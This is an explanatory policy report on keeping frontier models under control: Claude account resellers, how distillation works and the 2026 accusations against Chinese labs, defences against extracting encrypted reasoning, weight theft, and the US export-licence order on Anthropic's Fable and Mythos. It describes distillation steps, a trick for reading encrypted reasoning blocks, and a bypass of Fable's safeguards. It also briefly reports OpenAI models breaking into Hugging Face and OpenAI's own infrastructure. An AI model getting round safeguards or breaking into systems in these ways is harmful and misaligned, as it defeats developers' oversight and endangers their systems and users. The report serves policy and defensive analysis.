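Bans have made access unreliable for some buyers. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts. For a while, he bought a replacement each time. Macheng Shen, an independent researcher, had two accounts banned and then paid about $190 for another that he never managed to use. One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the identity check, and offered no refund.

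Yet the market was still active on 8 November 2026, when an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 sellers who offered help with Claude's identity checks, at prices from 65 yuan (about $10). The reports of bans come from buyers and sellers, and they don't show what share of resold accounts Anthropic catches. They suggest that enforcement has made resold access more expensive and less dependable but hasn't ended it.

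Some buyers may leave Claude if another product is good enough. Liu said he might spend his money on Google's Gemini if he lost another Claude account, partly because Gemini had solved a problem that Claude couldn't. That would reduce demand for Claude resellers but move a Chinese customer from one American developer to another.

A developer probably gains more by finding all of a reseller's accounts and banning them together than by banning them one at a time. It could buy access from the reseller, send a distinctive request and search its own logs for it. If the request appears, the developer can identify the account that sent it and look for others with the same payment or registration details. If it doesn't appear, the reseller may be serving a different model or buying the developer's model through a cloud platform whose logs the developer can't search.

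## Preventing copying through distillation and theft of weights

A competitor can copy a restricted model by distilling it or by stealing its weights. Distillation requires another model and the computing power to train it, and produces only an approximation of the original, whereas stealing the weights gives the competitor the model itself. Resellers make distillation easier because they can sell a laboratory in a blocked country access to thousands of accounts at once.

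### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. A competitor would go about it roughly like this.

1. The competitor chooses a skill at which the teacher is better, such as repairing large programs, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning it can see.
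3. It filters the answers. Software can run the code or compare a mathematical result with a known solution, and the competitor discards wrong answers, refusals and duplicates.
4. It trains the student, which is usually a working language model already, to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. The error is 2.3 if p was 10% and 0.1 if p was 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring the average down.
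5. It tests the student on new problems and returns to step 1 for whatever the student still does badly.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. The student model can then learn by trial and error, with training reinforcing the kinds of answers that score well.

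### What a student learns

Distillation transfers reasoning well on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two copies of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy by trial and error, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek trained the other, distilled copy on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its own R1 model, and it scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the distilled copy scored 62.1%, the other copy 55.0% and R1 71.5%, so distillation recovered less of R1's ability there.

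A distiller may not need many examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen questions raised the score to only 36.7%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 raised it to 53.3%, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem test than the careful selection produced. Google later stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

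Distillation does a poor job of transferring abilities outside the tasks covered by the training data. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well enough to impress human raters, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks missing from their training data. Those models were small by today's standards, and their training data mostly lacked the long reasoning that later distillers collected.

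Distillation is also likely to strip out safeguards. A student model can't acquire the teacher's classifiers from its answers, and a distiller has an incentive to discard refusals at step 3. The student could therefore learn to find software flaws without learning when to refuse.

### Permitted and forbidden distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. An outsider's right to distil a model depends on the licence or contract that covers it. Anthropic's terms forbid the large-scale copying it has complained about, and the accused companies allegedly also used false accounts to get around its country restrictions.

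American companies have broken similar rules. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. China's Commerce Ministry has accused Washington of a double standard and says that American developers distil Chinese models too (National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). That comparison is weaker where the Chinese model is open-weight and its licence allows distillation. The American complaint is strongest about the fake accounts, since almost everyone uses distillation.

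### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of what it called the largest known attack of this kind on the company. The operators mainly sought Claude's skills in software engineering and long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

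In September, OpenAI described a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and Anthropic said Moonshot had relayed customer requests to Claude through a network of fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives figures for both.

| Accused | Accuser | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
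| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Anthropic, June | Over 28.8 million, in 45 days | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | Almost 300,000, in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 |
| People associated with Moonshot, possibly with others | OpenAI, September | 16,000, in two days | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

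A limit on each account can fail to stop a coordinated collection. In the Alibaba case, the average account sent about 26 requests a day, which a programmer could easily exceed. If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 requests a day, 25,000 accounts could still have sent 2.5 million a day and finished the collection in 12 days.

Some accounts must have been much busier than the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts in the campaign reported in February. Even 999 accounts would have had to average about 3,400 requests each, so per-account limits may have caught or slowed some of them.

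### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

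The match to named employees is strong evidence if it is correct. An internet address alone would be much weaker evidence, because it may belong to a reseller with many customers. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't see who sent the requests, though they can compare the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI's account is more tentative. The company attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether all the operators worked together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The requests OpenAI counted were attempts, and it didn't disclose how many succeeded.

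On 8 September, three US agencies made the broadest accusation so far. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies may have intelligence that the US companies lack, but parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind. The advisory also says Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so Moonshot did not need false accounts to use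 it.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. The day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

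### Finding related accounts

Since limits on single accounts don't work well, developers look for accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, according to Anthropic. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large company. The content of requests can also reveal a campaign. One request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts are probably coordinated.

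Anthropic now bans some accounts less than two hours after a distillation campaign begins, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September, it has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. Some legitimate customers are charged too, although Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%. The company says it has given up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation.

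The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil a training set before the distiller noticed, although the agencies say Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. It also has the same drawback for wrongly suspected customers as Fable's original invisible safeguard.

### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning is valuable for training because it shows how to reach an answer, so leading developers encrypt it. The customer receives an unreadable block and sends it back with the next request, which lets the model continue its work without the developer storing the block.

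In 2026, distillers found a way to read these blocks without breaking the encryption. They copied a block into a different conversation and asked the model to write out its contents. Researchers tested a similar method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. According to Tom's Hardware, their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), describes feeding a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to the companies.

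Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one repair, in which the system checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and rejects the request if anything has changed. On several newer models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, which makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

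The rule forces some honest developers to rewrite their software. Programs often shorten a long conversation by editing its earlier parts, which now causes an error. Developers can choose to drop the reasoning instead, but the model may use many more tokens. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August, so older accounts have probably become more valuable to resellers.

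Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The figure comes from Anthropic's own early measurements and, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers can still collect final answers and finished code, and the *s1* result suggests that a small, well-chosen set of reasoning examples can be nearly as useful as a large one. The new methods could therefore weaken a distiller's model by much less than 90%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

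### Sharing signals and going to court

A distiller can spread its requests over several developers and cloud platforms so that none sees the whole campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share signs of distillation, partly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. If one company bans an account, another can look for the same payment details or prompts. The companies are unsure how much information antitrust law lets them share, according to The Slop, a news aggregator. Sharing also reduces customers' privacy, and if one provider flags an innocent customer by mistake, others could act on the same flag.

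One company's defences against distillation also achieve less when other companies' defences are weak. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar protections, because distillers would otherwise move to the service that was easiest to copy.

A developer can sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind the false accounts and then enforce a judgment, probably in China. It might also have to reveal how it detects distillers. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

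### US measures against distillation

By mid-November 2026, the US government had issued more accusations and advice than penalties. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The September advisory added technical recommendations, which companies don't have to follow.

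Members of Congress have proposed several stronger measures:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models. It would then consider sanctions, including a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it (The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November.
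- The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.
- The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using certain Chinese models, or software that relies on them.
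- A section of the Senate's defence bill would extend a Pentagon ban to models substantially derived from the listed Chinese ones, including by distillation.

As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any of the accused model developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. A listing could cut a company off from American technology and worry its customers, but it wouldn't directly stop anyone who already buys access under false names. The two procurement measures would reduce American demand for the copies. The Pentagon would have to work out which models count as derived, which may be impossible if a developer doesn't disclose its training data.

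The administration also doesn't want to restrict open-weight models in general. In July, it defended them the same week it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported.

### How much distillation explains

The US agencies say distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The opposing view is that talent, research and computing power explain most of their progress. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi's success owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources.

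Distillation probably can't account for all of a model's training. The agencies speak of billions of tokens taken from American models, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Even 100 billion would be less than 1% of that. A company still has to build a capable model before distillation can teach it much. But the copied material is more valuable than its small share of the tokens suggests, because a few hundred thousand good examples at the end of training can greatly improve a model's reasoning, as DeepSeek's own experiment showed. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were many times that number.

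It is unclear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable and also used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. If so, Moonshot presumably needed a lot of computing power as well as Fable's answers. It also had little time to collect those answers. Fable was on sale for only three days in June before it returned in July, the month Kimi K3 came out. Still, a short collection might have been enough for a last round of training.

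The best test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. On the available evidence, distillation probably saves them time and money on particular skills, especially coding and long tasks, while most of the underlying ability comes from their own training. Anthropic's new defences may provide a rougher test. If they work and other developers adopt them, companies that depended on distillation should fall further behind.

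### Theft of weights

A developer can ban accounts that distill its model, but it loses every control at once if someone steals the weights. The thief may not have to train the model to stop refusing requests, because developers keep some versions for their own safety tests, and these almost never refuse.

The best-known leak of model weights followed an authorized release rather than a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded.

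Developers that keep the weights on their own computers have to stop intruders and dishonest staff from stealing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes about 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
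| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

A developer that is safe from criminals may still lose its weights to a government. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard aimed at most non-state attackers, but not at state programmes that specifically targeted the company. One of its protections limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice. The limit also hinders researchers who legitimately need to move large files.

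More recent evidence is patchy and not very reassuring. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the OpenAI account that Hansen cites. This suggests that a capable attacker starting inside the company might get quite far, though it doesn't show that the models could have taken the weights. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave developers' written commitments on containment suggest the same.

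Selling a model through a cloud platform increases the risk of theft if the platform runs the model on its own computers. The weights then exist in more places and more people look after them, so a developer with excellent security could still have them stolen through a partner's mistake.

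## Requiring an export licence for model access

Developers choose most of the controls described so far themselves or agree them with partners. In June 2026, the US government used export law to control access to an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

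### What counts as an export

US export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. For some items and destinations, a company needs an export licence, which is government permission to send the item abroad.

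Exports include physical shipments and files sent over the internet. The rules also cover re-exports, in which an item moves from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A cloud platform that copied a controlled model from a data centre in Ireland to one in Germany would be re-exporting it.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule addresses the risk that an engineer who learns a secret manufacturing process in Texas can take that knowledge home without customs detecting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the US, as well as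 organisations incorporated elsewhere.

The Anthropic order applied these rules to the use of a model. The table shows what the order meant for some hypothetical users, assuming that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it to them.

| User | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Nothing leaves the country or reaches a foreign person |
| Indian citizen in Ohio with US permanent residency | No | Permanent residents aren't foreign persons |
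| Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office | Yes | Deemed export to Canada |
| Hospital in Lyon | Yes | Export to France |
| US citizen working in Paris | Yes, on the letter's wording | Export to France, whatever the user's nationality |

Anthropic's summary of the order mentions only foreign nationals. The letter also covers exports "to any destination worldwide", so an American in Paris would need a licence too.

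### What an is-informed letter does

BIS normally controls an item by putting it on a public list. Companies can usually comment on a proposed rule first, and the final rule applies to everyone who exports the item.

BIS can skip these steps with an is-informed letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately and doesn't apply to the company's competitors. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

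The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

A letter is useful in an emergency because it gives the company no time to rush out shipments before a new rule takes effect. But outsiders may never learn that the letter exists, let alone whether the reasons for it were good. The public could read the Anthropic letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

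### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, according to Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the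 White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

On Friday, 12 June, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the company refused. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials gave the company a 90-minute deadline in a call at about 1 p.m. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the deadline in the later letter instead. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

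The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic must apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

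By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off every customer from both models. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

It was initially unclear which model Amazon had tested. An official told Axios that a company had jailbroken Mythos, but Anthropic's account makes clear that the report was about Fable. The difference matters because Mythos users were vetted partners who already had looser safeguards. The letter covered both models, but a way around Fable's safeguards was not evidence that those partners were misusing Mythos.

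### Amazon's position

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold Anthropic's models through Amazon Web Services. The shutdown therefore cost Amazon sales and threatened the value of its investment.

This makes it hard to believe that Amazon exaggerated the danger simply to hurt Anthropic. A company that distributes a model also has good reason to test it, because an attacker could be one of its own customers. But Amazon had close access to both Anthropic and the government, and telling the Treasury secretary was a drastic way to report a bug. Jassy may not have expected the government to respond as it did. He was reportedly one of several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models, so his call may not have been decisive.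 Kessler later said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick exempted organisations listed in an annex, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but Fable remained offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the exemption covered over 100 US companies and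 federal agencies.

The model with weaker safeguards came back first. The government could check a list of organisations in advance, which it couldn't do with everyone who might buy Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own apps and API, with the cloud platforms to follow. Mythos did not immediately return to everyone who had used it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, but it said it was still working with the government to restore their access.

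Both later letters removed the licence requirement instead of granting a licence. The case therefore shows little about how BIS would judge an ordinary application to export a model, how long that would take, or what evidence an applicant would need.

### The government's security case

One of the government's reasons for the order, given in its letter, was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

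David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, instead emphasised the jailbreak, which he said could make a cyber weapon operable. He said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

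An official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the government wanted to keep the model locked down until it had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model through distillation.

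These concerns call for different solutions. A better classifier for hacking requests can block a known jailbreak, but it doesn't repair government computers or stop a distiller from collecting answers about ordinary programming. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added the classifier, so the jailbreak was probably its main concern, or at least the one it could most easily declare solved.

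The government may also have wanted to show its displeasure with Anthropic. A source told Axios that Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" bothered officials, and the company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. However, the government also got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests that its concerns extended beyond Anthropic.

### Anthropic's reply

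Anthropic argued that Fable had done nothing unusual. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known.

In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and weaker models could write the report's one exploit demonstration. Kimi is a Chinese model, so a Chinese intelligence agency would have little need for Fable to do this.

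Katie Moussouris, a security expert, agreed that the government had overreacted. She said the researchers behind the Amazon report had prompted the model as a defender would and had not jailbroken it. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the report, although Anthropic had asked her to review it.

The comparison with other models strongly suggests that these particular answers added little danger. The same technique might still have produced something worse on different software, and the NSA may have had that in mind. The public can't judge this without seeing the agency's analysis.

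Kessler's testimony doesn't help the government much here. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But if Anthropic is right that even the old safeguards impressed CAISI's researchers, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts thought well of. The researchers may still have considered the model so dangerous that even a small failure of the safeguards was unacceptable, or they may have formed their good opinion of the safeguards only after the order.

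### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

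Both provisions can justify a licence requirement only if something is exported, and this is the weakest part of the government's case. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting someone abroad use it remotely, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on these opinions and that they remain on the BIS website (Mondaq, 2026). Fable's customers send prompts and receive answers, but never receive the weights or source code.

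A 2016 rule also helps Anthropic. BIS explained there that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't a release either, because such access doesn't reveal the technology.

The government could respond that distillation makes a model different from ordinary software. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, yet the regulations expressly exclude giving object code to a foreign person in the US from the definition of a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because large-scale distillation may be easier than reconstructing a complex program. But distillation requires many answers, so it is a better argument for restricting bulk collection than for requiring a licence for a single prompt.

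Much depends on what the government says it is controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

| What the government controls | Who needs a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights, or anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary API customers never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive those outputs | The letter restricts the models, not particular outputs |
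| Access to the running model | Every foreign user, whatever the request | BIS has said that remote use of software is not an export |

A rule about outputs would avoid some of the difficulties, because a user clearly receives an answer. If the answer contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, the government could argue that the answer was itself "technology". But such a rule would still let foreign customers use Fable for harmless tasks, such as writing a wedding speech. To justify banning all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

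The worldwide scope is another problem. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto. The government could argue that anyone abroad might pass access on to China, and the reseller market makes this plausible. However, resellers have also used American shell companies, which the order would not have covered.

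Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least superficially plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government's argument is strongest for foreign employees who can handle the weights, and much weaker for customers who only send prompts, by far the largest group affected.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule on weights

When Lutnick sent his letter, Congress was already considering a bill that would give BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items its rules cover.

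Critics of the order argue that Congress wouldn't need to grant a power that BIS already had. This is a reasonable argument but doesn't settle the question, because legislators sometimes write down an existing power to remove doubt about it. The bill also might not solve the whole problem, because BIS would still have to show that an AI model is an item covered by its rules.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the export control list and limited chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and Mayer Brown describes its approach as a policy of non-enforcement. Commerce therefore had no working list entry for model weights to rely on when it wanted to restrict Fable a year later.

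Even the 2025 rule might not have been enough to require a licence for model access. It covered weights but did not address whether a model itself counts as technology. It could have required a licence to send Fable's weights to a data centre in France, but it didn't clearly require one to let a customer in France use the model running on a computer in Virginia.

Mayer Brown suggests that if the government wants a lasting control, BIS could publish technical thresholds under a temporary category on its control list. Developers would then know which models concern the government, and competitors with equally capable models would face the same rule.

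### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for litigators, sued over the order on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and had instantly lost its main development tool. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

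Legion asked the court to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred the president from using a separate emergency-powers law, the basis for many US sanctions, to restrict such materials.

The court never decided these questions. Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government can therefore try the same approach again, and the next company to receive a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

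A future case could end the same way. A company can lose a lot of business in three weeks, but that is little time to get a final judgment. The developer may also prefer to negotiate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale.

### A fast order that hit the wrong people

The order took effect quickly. Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June, and by the following night nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. The shutdown took less than five hours from the letter's arrival, which was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. However, users still had three days of answers from Fable, including any that distillers had collected.

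Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Approved Mythos users waited two weeks for permission to return, and Fable users waited almost three. If a government restricts access before examining the evidence, it can cause weeks of disruption over a problem that turns out to be minor.

The order was also very imprecise. Its stated purpose was to keep the models from a few countries' military-intelligence services, but it cut off customers with no connection to those services, including Americans. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so users there depended largely on resellers. A nationality rule would make some of the resellers' accounts harder to open, but it would not stop an American citizen from renting one out.

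Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough for Anthropic to comply, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the US. Checking everyone's passport would also have been imperfect, because a permanent resident and a visitor can both hold Indian passports, but only the permanent resident may use the model.

Business accounts are harder still. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 50 of them foreign nationals, who all use Fable through one program connected to Anthropic's API. Anthropic sees a single American customer. Only the employer knows who the 50 are, and it may not know that the program uses Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that some software automatically switches to the newest model. It advises them to find every such connection, check which foreign employees can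 reach it, and prepare to block the model or use another one.

The order hindered cyber defenders. Glasswing partners lost the model they were using to find flaws, although Anthropic had vetted the partners and the complaint concerned a different version of the model. Attackers with other models could carry on as before. The order also barred some of Anthropic's researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that these could include people needed to fix the safeguards.

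The damage to trust may outlast the shutdown. Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight, and the Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

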